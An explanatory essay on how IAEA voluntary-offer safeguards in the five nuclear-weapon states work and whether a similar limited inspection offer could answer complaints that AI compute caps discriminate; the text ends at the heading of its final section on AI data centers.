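# Voluntary nuclear safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states as a model for inspecting the leading AI states

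## Nuclear inspections, the treaty that applies them unequally, and proposed limits on AI computing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium into weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires these inspections in every member state except the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All five have nonetheless signed voluntary-offer agreements, under which a state lists some of its civil sites and the IAEA chooses which of those, if any, to inspect.

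People who want international limits on advanced AI often take the nuclear inspection system as a model. Many of them propose a ceiling on computing power, which is most concentrated in American and Chinese firms. Critics call such ceilings discriminatory. The nuclear-weapon states faced the same complaint in the 1960s and voluntarily offered to accept inspections, partly in response. A similar offer covering American or Chinese data centers is therefore an obvious idea, and the nuclear record is the best available evidence on whether it would satisfy critics.

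### Safeguards at one reactor

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* describes them as technical measures for independently verifying that all of a state's nuclear material is accounted for and that none has gone into weapons. An ordinary power reactor in Japan shows how they work.

Japan starts by declaring the reactor. The government sends the IAEA the plant's design information and an inventory of its nuclear material, then reports every change. The accounting is ordinary bookkeeping. If the reactor site held 400 fuel assemblies in January, received 60 and shipped out 40, it should now hold 420.

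Inspectors then compare the records with the fuel. They count the assemblies. Because a dummy assembly would pass a count, they also use instruments that measure nuclear content without altering the item. At plants that handle powders or liquids, they can also send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and seals that reveal tampering. Some sensors run unattended for long periods and transmit their readings off-site.

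How often inspectors return depends on how easily a thief or a government could use the material in a bomb. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium within one month, of plutonium still in used reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. The state and the IAEA negotiate practical details, such as access and frequency, in a separate document.

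IAEA safeguards are cheap by the standards of international security. The Department of Energy's booklet puts the agency's staff at about 270 inspectors and its 2020 verification budget at roughly 148 million euros, and compares that budget with the more than $5 billion a year that New York City spends on its police. If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

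In the system's first decades, inspectors went to the places that a state had declared, and they missed a secret weapons program that Iraq, an NPT member, had built elsewhere. After the IAEA uncovered the program in 1991, it put much more effort into checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, an add-on agreement that gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, notes that the protocol remains optional for NPT members.

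### What each class of state owes

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five states meet this definition, and no others can. Liou counts 186 other parties to the treaty as of September 2022 in the IAEA article *Legally bound*.

Those 186 states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III also requires each to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which means declaring all nuclear material in all peaceful activities and letting the IAEA verify it. Liou counted 181 states with such an agreement in force. In exchange, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy.

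The five nuclear-weapon states owe much less. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and toward nuclear disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the states with nuclear arsenals. But the article sets no deadline for disarmament and gives the IAEA nothing to inspect.

The exemption has a logic, whether or not it is fair, because safeguards check whether a state is keeping a promise. If Japan moved plutonium from a power plant into a warhead, it would break its central promise in the NPT. The United States made no promise in that treaty to stop producing warheads, so an inspector at an American power plant has no equivalent breach to look for.

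### What a compute cap would limit

A compute cap is an agreed limit on computing. It can apply to a single training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model, or to the total computing capacity that a company or state may operate. Training runs are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much.

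A top AI chip of GPT-4's generation could perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, but training runs typically get well under half of that. At 40 percent of full speed, ten thousand such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and a thousand would take most of a year. A cap on training therefore limits the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, while a cap on capacity limits only the number of chips.

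The machines sit in AI data centers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, defines an AI data center as connected buildings and equipment under common ownership or control that develop or run AI models at scale. The definition also covers any such site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks built to take at least 20 kilowatts each.

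Belfield favors limiting computing, though the worry is about what AI systems can do, because governments can count computing before a model is trained but often learn what the model can do only afterward. Computing is also physical and scarce. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield compares the number of manufacturers with that for equipment on the nuclear exporters' control lists, where each item has between 6 and 59 worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have three or fewer.

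The sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Belfield projected that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, the demand of a city of a million people. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

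Belfield acknowledges that the case assumes more computing will remain what makes models better. Better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would weaken the case, and AI developers now disagree about whether a limit should count operations at all.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

No international agreement contains a compute cap. The closest thing to a treaty text is a research proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, and tracks AI chips to check compliance. An open letter also asks the US government to support international work on the tools for "pacing" AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as moderating when AIs above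 a specified capability level are developed. A compute cap is only one way to do this.

In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's permanent ban covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That ban does not depend on computing, but the bill's temporary pause does. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and has set rules. This threshold is low, since GPT-4, released in 2023, used twice as much by Belfield's figure.

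The bill also bans any system with a listed "precursor" trait, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen points out in a hostile but detailed article for Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate such research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw products already in use.

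Neither the superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders nor the data center moratorium is law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the ban was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since swept the November midterm elections, so the balance of votes will change in January. But Casar says his priority for the new Congress is a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which would not need a compute cap. President Trump is an obstacle either way. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

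The United States already restricts China's access to computing unilaterally. American export controls limit which chips Chinese firms can buy, and a Commerce Department rule in November closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing in overseas data centers. China has no say in these rules and no right to inspect anything in return.

### Unequal burden and unequal rights

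"Discriminatory" can mean two different things here, and people who use the word do not always say which.

One complaint is that some states bear the cost, delay and exposure of inspection while their competitors do not. Suppose two power companies run the same model of reactor, one in Japan and one in Ohio. The Japanese company must keep records for the IAEA, host its inspectors and allow its cameras in the plant. The Ohio company must do the same only if the US government has listed its plant and the IAEA has then selected it. Concerns about burden came up again in the 1990s, when several states, particularly those with large civil nuclear industries, objected to the extra declarations and visits being drafted into the Additional Protocol.

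The AI version comes mostly from inside the United States. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, 2026, describes the position of Anthropic and many China hawks that America can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down in parallel. Casar has heard a similar argument from parts of the tech industry, which resist a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. Inspection would presumably cause much shorter delays, but if the loss accrues evenly, each week would still cost about $10 million.

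The other complaint is that some states may keep or control what others are denied. The clearest example is the NPT's cutoff, which lets only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. China tested in 1964 and may keep its arsenal, while India first tested in 1974 and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Inspections would not change this inequality. Even if the IAEA inspected every American power reactor, the treaty would still allow the United States to have nuclear weapons and forbid Japan from acquiring them.

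Belfield's own proposal for AI includes an agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. Any state could apply, so the rule is formally equal, but in practice the United States and its allies control the supply and would be withholding chips from others. Belfield also suggests that an American-led project could carry out the largest training runs, which would give one group of states a privilege that others could not gain through certification. A compute cap could produce the same result less visibly. If the leading states kept the models they had already trained above the cap and everyone else had to stay below it, the date of the agreement would divide states much as January 1, 1967 does in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

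An offer of inspection speaks directly to the first complaint. It can answer the second only if the rule behind it treats states alike.

### Who would inspect the leaders

A compute cap differs sharply from the NPT in which states it mainly restricts. The NPT's main prohibition applies to states without nuclear weapons, so inspectors go to those states. A cap that also bound the United States and China would mainly restrict the states with the most computing, where a serious violation would be most likely. Inspectors who visited only the other states would mostly be checking countries that could not exceed the limit.

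Someone therefore has to inspect the leading AI states, and current proposals differ on who should do it. The data center moratorium bill would give the job to the US Secretary of Energy, who could send inspectors and issue subpoenas. That might satisfy Congress, but it would hardly satisfy Beijing, just as a Chinese ministry's assurance would hardly satisfy Washington. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections", which suggests that the two countries would inspect each other. Belfield proposes building up an international agency in stages, ending with trial inspections of data centers.

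The nuclear-weapon states opened only sites of their own choosing to inspectors, a middle course between refusing inspection and accepting it everywhere. Nobody seems to have worked out in detail how this would apply to data centers, so the AI version has to be inferred from the nuclear agreements and their results.

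## What a voluntary-offer agreement lets inspectors do

The United States and the IAEA signed their voluntary-offer agreement in November 1977, and it took effect in December 1980. In July 1983 the United States added a new uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, to the list of sites it was willing to open to the agency. The IAEA selected the plant in August, and its inspectors had access for about two years. The plant came off the list after the Department of Energy canceled the project and the nuclear material left the site. This history appears in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a State Department page that also prints the agreement.

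An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Portsmouth did this with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders arranged in groups called cascades. Centrifuges can produce fuel for a power station or, with more enrichment, material for a bomb.

### Getting onto the list

In Article 1 of the agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/288), the United States permits safeguards on all nuclear material in all facilities on its territory, excluding only facilities associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The agreement does not define that phrase, and the US government alone decides which facilities it covers. The government gives the IAEA a list of sites it considers free of such activities, and may add or remove sites "as it deems appropriate". The exclusion clearly covers a warhead factory and not an ordinary commercial reactor, but Portsmouth was less obvious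 because it belonged to the Department of Energy, which also runs the nuclear weapons complex.

The eligible list had more than 200 sites when the agreement took effect. By 1998 it had 250, according to DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary from the Defense Department program that prepares American sites for inspections. Of these, 214 held licenses from the civil nuclear regulator and 36 were Department of Energy facilities.

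Under Article 2, the IAEA chooses which listed sites to safeguard, so a site can be listed without being inspected. The United States cannot make this choice, but it has some influence over the method. Both sides must agree that the method takes account of the US government's duty not to discriminate between similar American companies. A fuel manufacturer would have a fair complaint, for example, if inspectors came every year but never visited its rival.

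The IAEA never meant to inspect every site it was offered. During the talks on these agreements in the early 1970s, governments realized that the United States and Britain would offer about as many sites as existed in all the states without nuclear weapons, and that inspecting them all would double the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed concentrating on sites with advanced designs and on those that mattered most to international competition, and in 1976 the IAEA's director general told its board that the agency would follow those criteria. Portsmouth seems to have met both, since it used new technology and enrichment is an export business.

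In *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), von Baeckmann, then an adviser to the IAEA's head of safeguards, mentions other factors that affect which sites are selected: obligations left over from older agreements, opportunities to train inspectors and develop techniques, rotation among similar sites, and low cost. He says the agency inspected only a small share of eligible sites to save money. Its first American selections, in early 1981, were two power reactors and one fuel factory. Until 1988 it replaced them with other facilities about every two years.

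### Inside a selected site

Once the IAEA selects an American site, Article 3(c) requires it to use the same procedures that it uses at similar sites in states without nuclear weapons. The offer was meant to show that safeguards would not put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and it could not have shown this if American sites had faced easier inspections.

Under Articles 42 to 46, the government first sends the IAEA the site's design information, which covers what the plant does, its capacity and layout, how nuclear material moves through it, and how the operator accounts for that material. Inspectors can visit to check that the building matches the description. The agency then divides the site into material balance areas, where it can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. It also picks "strategic points", where it can use measurements, cameras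 or seals to get the information it needs.

The agreement gives the state some protection at this stage. If the United States considers a drawing especially sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to study it on American premises and leave it there. The government can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors can account for the material entering and leaving without needing to learn exactly what happens in between.

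The two sides next negotiate a facility attachment, a document that states how the general rules will apply at that site. Owners of licensed plants can take part in the talks. The agreement calls for "every effort" to finish within 90 days, but the attachments for the first three American sites took about a year. The government must give the IAEA an initial report on the site's nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the site is selected. Inspectors can make ad hoc visits to check that report while the negotiations continue, as they did at the first three sites.

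Inspectors then carry out routine inspections, with the same kinds of checks on records and material as in Japan. But under Article 74, routine access covers only the strategic points and the records, so an inspector at Portsmouth had no general right to move freely around the plant.

Article 78 also limits how much routine inspection a site can receive. It counts in person-days, where one person-day is one inspector's access to a site for up to eight hours. A power reactor can receive at most 50 a year. For a plant that handles low-enriched uranium, the maximum is

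100 + 0.4 × E

person-days, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". That unit weights uranium by its usefulness for weapons. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Suppose a fuel factory processes 500,000 kilograms of uranium a year at 4 percent enrichment. E is 500,000 × 0.04², or 800, so the factory can receive up to 420 person-days a year, more than one inspector's full-time work.

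Plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium have a higher limit of 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is greater. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium could receive up to 600 person-days. These are all maximums, and Article 76 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspection to the minimum needed.

Most sites get a week's notice of a routine visit. The most sensitive, including plants that process plutonium, get at least 24 hours. The IAEA can make some routine inspections without warning, and at Portsmouth its inspectors had a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. American officials may accompany inspectors as long as they do not delay them. The United States may also reject an individual inspector, though the IAEA's board can take up the matter if repeated refusals hinder inspections.

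Article 5 requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. The agency may not pass what it obtains to any state, organization or person, apart from specific information for its own board and for staff who need it. It can publish a summary of the material under safeguards only if the board decides to and the United States consents. DTIRP describes the loss of classified and proprietary information as the main American security concern about the agreement. But the restriction also prevents foreign competitors, whom the inspections were supposed to reassure, from seeing the detailed results.

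Either side can end inspections at a site. The IAEA can drop the site from its selection, which leaves it on the eligible list. The United States can take the site off the list under Article 34 by telling the IAEA the date of removal and what nuclear material the site contains. It normally has to do this in advance, but "in exceptional circumstances" it can remove a site without warning. Portsmouth's removal was uneventful because the project was over and the nuclear material had already gone.

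### Sites that report without routine inspections

Australia and several other states wanted every eligible American site to carry at least some of the burden of safeguards, even if inspectors never came. One idea was to make all of them submit design information and accounts of their nuclear material. The IAEA feared that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff, so the negotiators let it choose which sites would have to report. A protocol attached to the agreement contains the rules for these sites.

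A site selected under the protocol does much of what Portsmouth did. It supplies design information, keeps accounting and operating records for at least five years, and provides the figures for regular reports on its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit with at least a week's notice, either to verify the design information or for another purpose both sides have agreed on. They do not make routine inspections to check the material itself.

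The protocol also prepares sites for full safeguards. If the IAEA later selects a reporting site for inspection, any existing paperwork that meets the requirements carries over. A site that has finished its period of inspection can switch to reporting only, largely using its old documents. The IAEA first selected sites under the protocol around early 1982, choosing two commercial fuel factories. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for full safeguards or for reporting only.

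A listed site that the IAEA has not selected in either way keeps no records for the agency and receives no visits under the 1977 agreement. Most American sites on the eligible list have been in this position.

### What the inspectors verify

Under Article 28 of the American agreement, the IAEA tries to detect in good time the withdrawal of a significant quantity of safeguarded material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Those terms permit the United States to withdraw material whenever it wants. Unlike safeguards in Japan, inspections under the agreement do not test for diversion to weapons.

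Suppose the IAEA is safeguarding 50 kilograms of plutonium at an American storage site. If officials secretly removed some of it, they would violate the agreement, and the inspectors' measurements and seals should reveal the loss. But under Article 12 the officials could notify the IAEA and then move the plutonium to a weapons plant. Safeguards would end when it left the site, and the inspectors would have no violation to report.

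The State Department says explicitly that the agreement places no limits on how the United States uses nuclear material, so the IAEA's conclusions have to allow for material being withdrawn from safeguards. The agency's finding for 2016, quoted by the disarmament website Hiroshima for Global Peace, was that material under safeguards at selected sites in the five nuclear-weapon states had either remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow. Von Baeckmann admits that such inspections make no direct contribution to non-proliferation, but credits them with helping to persuade other states to accept safeguards.

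The right to withdraw has one restriction. The 1977 agreement suspended safeguards that the United States had accepted on some material under earlier agreements. In return, Article 22 requires the United States to keep at least an equivalent amount and composition of material under safeguards at all times. In August 1981, for example, the IAEA selected a decommissioned government research reactor used to store plutonium, which satisfied an existing obligation to safeguard two kilograms of it. The amount of material that must stay under safeguards is small compared with the American stockpile.

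President Clinton used the same agreement for a more ambitious purpose. In September 1993 he announced that the United States would place material it no longer needed for defense under IAEA safeguards, and highly enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington State followed. The State Department says this was meant to show that dismantling weapons was irreversible. Inspectors could confirm that the material was still there, but the agreement did not prevent a later president from taking it back, so any assurance against that had to come from American policy.

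If the United States broke the agreement, the IAEA's board could call on it to remedy the breach and, if it did not, report it to the UN Security Council. The United States has a veto there, as do the other four nuclear-weapon states.

Under an AI agreement copied from this one, inspectors might confirm that an American data center's chips were where the government had declared them, but the United States would have accepted no limit on the training runs it used them for. That limit would have to come from a separate compute cap.

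### The British and French agreements

Britain's original agreement, INFCIRC/263, dates from September 1976 and took effect in August 1978. France signed its own, INFCIRC/290, in July 1978, and it took effect in September 1981. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) was also a party to both agreements, and its inspectors already had binding powers over civil nuclear material in both countries. The IAEA's *Texte de l’Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981) gives the text of France's agreement. Its *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021) gives Britain's current text, which replaced the original when the country left Euratom.

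| | United States | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material offered | All, except at sites with direct national security significance | All, except for national security reasons | Whatever civil material France designates |
| Who draws up the eligible list | US government | UK government | French government |
| Who selects sites for routine inspection | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
| Listed sites not selected for inspection | Report only if the IAEA selects them under the protocol | All report | All report |
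| IAEA's legal position | Right to apply safeguards | Right and duty at selected sites | Right and duty at selected sites |
| Withdrawing material | Advance notice, with no reason required | Advance notice, for national security reasons only | Advance notice, with no reason required |
| Euratom's part | None | A party until the end of 2020, none since | A party that sends the reports and inspects alongside the IAEA |

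The most important difference is in the first row. The American and British offers cover all civil activity outside the security exclusion, so either government would break its promise if it left an ordinary power station off the list. France promised only to accept safeguards on the material it designates, so it can leave out a civil site for any reason, or remove one later, without breaching its agreement.

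Britain has the strictest rule on withdrawal, since it may delete sites or take out material only for national security reasons. The US State Department says that sites are removed from the American list when they become associated with national security work, which resembles the British condition, but Article 34 of the American agreement allows removal "at any time". In all three countries the government judges its own reasons. There is some evidence that Britain has used its right sparingly. The UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017) says that withdrawals by then had involved only small quantities, for uses such as calibrating instruments, tracing chemicals in analysis and shielding against radiation.

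The difference between the IAEA's "duty" in Britain and France and its "right" in the United States is less important than it sounds. The duty applies only to sites on the eligible list that the IAEA has selected, and it does not require the agency to select more.

The reporting rules probably make more practical difference. Every listed site in Britain and France has to supply design information and accounts, whether or not inspectors visit routinely, and the IAEA can visit any of them to verify the initial report on its material. In the United States, such reports come only from sites the agency has selected, so a power station can be on the eligible list for decades without reporting anything to the IAEA under the 1977 agreement. A British station in the same position must report every change in its nuclear material.

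The French agreement works differently because Euratom also inspects the sites. Under the agreement's protocol, IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections at the selected sites and, where this is enough for their purposes, do their work by observing Euratom's inspectors. They can carry out their own checks if the detailed arrangements provide for it, or if something unforeseen makes it essential and urgent. The parties also agree in advance on the maximum amount of inspection at each site in normal operation. A French plant may therefore receive thorough international inspection, with the IAEA doing only part of it.

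None of the three agreements is permanent. The American one lasts as long as the United States belongs to the NPT, but either side may end it on six months' notice if they cannot agree on the changes it needs to keep serving its purpose. Under the British and French texts, a party may give six months' notice if, after consulting the others, it decides that the agreement can no longer serve its purpose.

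### Britain's agreement after Euratom

Britain needed a new safeguards agreement when it left Euratom, because Euratom was a party to the old one and passed British reports to the IAEA. Britain and the IAEA signed the replacement, INFCIRC/951, in June 2018. It took effect at 11 p.m. on December 31, 2020, when the original ended.

The offer itself barely changed. The new text keeps the exclusion for national security, the list of eligible sites, the IAEA's power to select from that list and the duty of unselected sites to report. But Britain must now maintain its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that system's findings. The national nuclear regulator, ONR, sends accounts and basic design information for every offered site to the IAEA, according to its *Voluntary Offer Agreement*.

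The sites the IAEA inspected before the change suggest what it considers worth inspecting. In 2017 they included the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst and the parts of the Sellafield complex that held separated plutonium. Enrichment technology and separated plutonium are both much closer to a weapon than the fuel in an ordinary power station.

### The Additional Protocols

All three states have also signed Additional Protocols. The IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements* explains that a state with comprehensive safeguards that signs an Additional Protocol must accept every measure in the model protocol, while a nuclear-weapon state may choose which measures to accept.

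The United States chose almost all of the measures in the model Additional Protocol. According to NRC's *Additional Protocol*, a page from the US nuclear regulator, the American text is nearly identical to the model except for an article that exempts sites and locations associated with activities of direct national security significance. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles the protocol for many private companies, says the exemption also covers information associated with those activities. Where the exemption does not apply, the United States can still insist on "managed access", which lets inspectors in under conditions that protect secrets. For example, a company might cover a control panel or keep visitors to an agreed route.

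Britain took a narrower approach. Its first protocol took effect in 2004 and ended with the old safeguards agreement. The current one, in the UK government's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024), mostly covers information that could help the IAEA find secret nuclear work in states without nuclear weapons. Britain reports nuclear research done for or with such a state, exports of specialized equipment to it, and the output of any uranium mine that supplies it. This reporting would not cover a British company that makes centrifuge parts only for British use.

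The British protocol lets inspectors go anywhere in a selected site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they ask during another inspection there. The IAEA can also name a location elsewhere in Britain and ask to test soil, water or other environmental samples for traces of nuclear work, if this would help it detect undeclared activity in a state without nuclear weapons. If Britain is "unable" to grant access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location or by other means.

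The British protocol has no general national-security article like the American one. Sensitive British work is protected by the protocol's limited scope, its allowance for cases where Britain cannot provide access, and managed access. Managed access covers commercial secrets, physical security and information that could help someone build a weapon, but it must not prevent the IAEA from resolving a question about whether Britain's declarations are correct and complete.

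France's Additional Protocol also took effect in 2004. Like the American and British ones, it provides for "complementary access", meaning visits beyond ordinary inspections. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the United States was the only nuclear-weapon state to have received such a visit by about 2017.

### The Chinese and Russian agreements

China and Russia offered less. The Soviet agreement, which took effect in June 1985 and which Russia inherited, covered only some peaceful facilities, namely several nuclear power stations and research reactors on a list that Moscow supplied. It gave the IAEA the right to apply safeguards but did not oblige it to do so. China's agreement followed in 1989. In 2016 the IAEA's list of sites under safeguards, or containing safeguarded material, included a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant in China, and a single storage site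 in Russia. Both countries have Additional Protocols, but neither provides for complementary access. A Chinese offer on data centers therefore might not start from the American text, since China's own nuclear precedent is much narrower.

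## The case that a limited offer by the leading states is enough

By 1967 West Germany, Italy and Japan had already had to accept that the NPT would keep them from building nuclear weapons, an inequality that an IAEA account calls a "discrimination of abstinence". They were much less willing to accept unequal inspection of their civil plants. Their companies competed with American and British firms, and they expected inspectors to interrupt production and learn trade secrets while those rivals were not inspected. Japan and all the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed the inspection article on these grounds.

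Houck, an American arms control official, says in *L'offre volontaire des Etats-Unis* (1985) that there was too little experience of inspection at commercial plants to tell how realistic the fears were.

### What the objectors asked for

Italy and Japan made this complaint in private, according to the U.S. Department of State's declassified history of the negotiations. In September 1967 Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, told American officials that Italy's constitution barred treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also worried that France might escape European inspection and attract nuclear investment. Japan's negotiator said his country's industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules and feared that inspectors would demand to see every facility, when checking the flow of nuclear material would be enough.

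Canada's representative at NATO said that Canada would reconsider its objection to "discriminatory" safeguards if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to accept safeguards on their own peaceful activities. He did not ask the same of the Soviet Union because he assumed Moscow would refuse.

President Johnson made the American offer on December 2, 1967, in a speech marking 25 years since the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards applied under the treaty, he would let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. A longer extract in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement* (Carter, 1978) shows that Johnson expressly included private companies' power-reactor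 fuel and the plants that made and reprocessed it, which were the businesses that foreign competitors cared about.

Britain followed on December 4, when a Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons that the government would open British sites to similar safeguards, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". France had stayed outside the treaty and made its offer later. The IAEA's board approved the French agreement in February 1978. According to its preamble, the purpose was to encourage more states to accept safeguards.

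West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". The Italian president welcomed it at once. The offers' effect on any government's decision is harder to establish, because the Europeans were also arguing about the future of Euratom's own inspections.

### The Australian compromise

Neither Johnson nor the British minister said how many sites inspectors would visit. That question came up in the IAEA's Safeguards Committee, which began work in June 1970 and held 82 sessions on the model agreement for states without nuclear weapons.

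Many of the governments there were worried about cost. In *Safeguards*, a 1971 set of essays by committee members, West Germany's representative in Vienna, Ungerer, describes one group of states as mainly concerned that the new inspections should cost them nothing. The *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) predicts that the cost of extending the existing system to the world's growing nuclear industry could become "extremely high" within twenty years, and that doing so would probably be inefficient too. Australian officials also wanted safeguards to be uniform and nondiscriminatory.

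If inspectors had covered every eligible site under the American and British offers, other members of the International Atomic Energy Agency would have paid part of the bill for inspections in two states that already had the bomb. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed Australia's proposal to save full inspections for the advanced and commercially sensitive sites.

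This is the best evidence for a limited offer. The same three governments had protested in September 1967, and their industries had the most to lose from unequal treatment. When they had to choose between wide coverage and a reasonable cost, they settled for inspection of the sites that competed with their own.

They probably expected more inspection than they got. Von Baeckmann says the suggestion at the time was to make between a fifth and a third of the effort that full safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states would have required, and that the IAEA never reached that level. Ungerer thought his country's remaining fears could disappear "entirely" once civil material in the nuclear-weapon states was "adequately safeguarded", which leaves open how much safeguarding would have been adequate.

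The inspection effort needed for full coverage did not fall. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) cites a 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate that inspecting all nuclear material at about 875 locations in the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year. The IAEA's existing work required 8,200.

Hibbs adds that inspecting one more site in a nuclear-weapon state would usually have little or no value. Inspectors could show that no civil material was going into weapons if they covered all civil sites, but if they cover only half, the government can take material from the other half. So once the IAEA has inspected enough sites to make the point about fairness, there is little reason to pay for more inspections until it can inspect nearly all of them.

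### Why a few sites might satisfy a competitor

Suppose a West German company is bidding against Exxon for a reactor fuel order in the early 1980s. The German company has inspectors in its factory and Exxon does not. If the IAEA then selects Exxon's factory in Richland, Washington, and inspects it by the same procedures, the German company can no longer complain that Exxon escapes inspection. Inspecting an old American research reactor would not resolve that complaint. About 80 of the roughly 250 sites on the American list in 1985 were research reactors, test reactors or similar installations.

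The IAEA selected Exxon's Richland factory in February 1981. Houck reports that inspectors spent an average of 34 person-days on the annual check of its stocks, and about five on each of the shorter visits they made every two and a half months. Exxon arranged its own stocktaking to begin just before the usual weekend shutdown. The inspectors started checking each area as Exxon's staff finished it, and by working through the evenings and the weekend they could finish before production was due to restart. The company estimated that inspection added 0.1 percent to the cost of making fuel.

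Paperwork was more of a nuisance. The American accounting system recorded nuclear material differently from the IAEA's, and inspectors and operators had trouble matching the two sets of figures. One operator suggested filing two sets of reports. Houck still concludes that inspection had not obstructed commercial plants or exposed their secrets. The cost figure comes from a single company, however, and he attributes it to excellent cooperation with the inspectors, so inspection could have been more burdensome for a less willing operator.

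Inspectors left Exxon's Richland plant in November 1983 but stayed in the German company's factory, so the burden was not equal over time. But if inspection adds 0.1 percent to costs, Exxon gains very little when its inspections end, and the German company has less to complain about. A limited offer can therefore work by showing that the burden is small, even if it does not equalize that burden.

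That only works if the test is fair. The inspected plant has to be one where disruption would hurt, and the inspectors have to use the same procedures they use abroad, as the American agreement requires. Competitors also need to learn how the inspections went. The agreement kept the IAEA's detailed findings confidential, but the US arms control agency paid Exxon to write its own account for publication. Exxon also presented its experience at professional meetings in Washington in 1982 and Versailles in 1983.

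The host government also gains a stake in the rules. An American official may not hear about a bad procedure that shuts a production line in Japan, but if it shuts one in Washington State, the owner will complain to Congress. Von Baeckmann lists as one benefit of inspecting the nuclear-weapon states that they come to understand such problems better.

### An offer covering AI data centers

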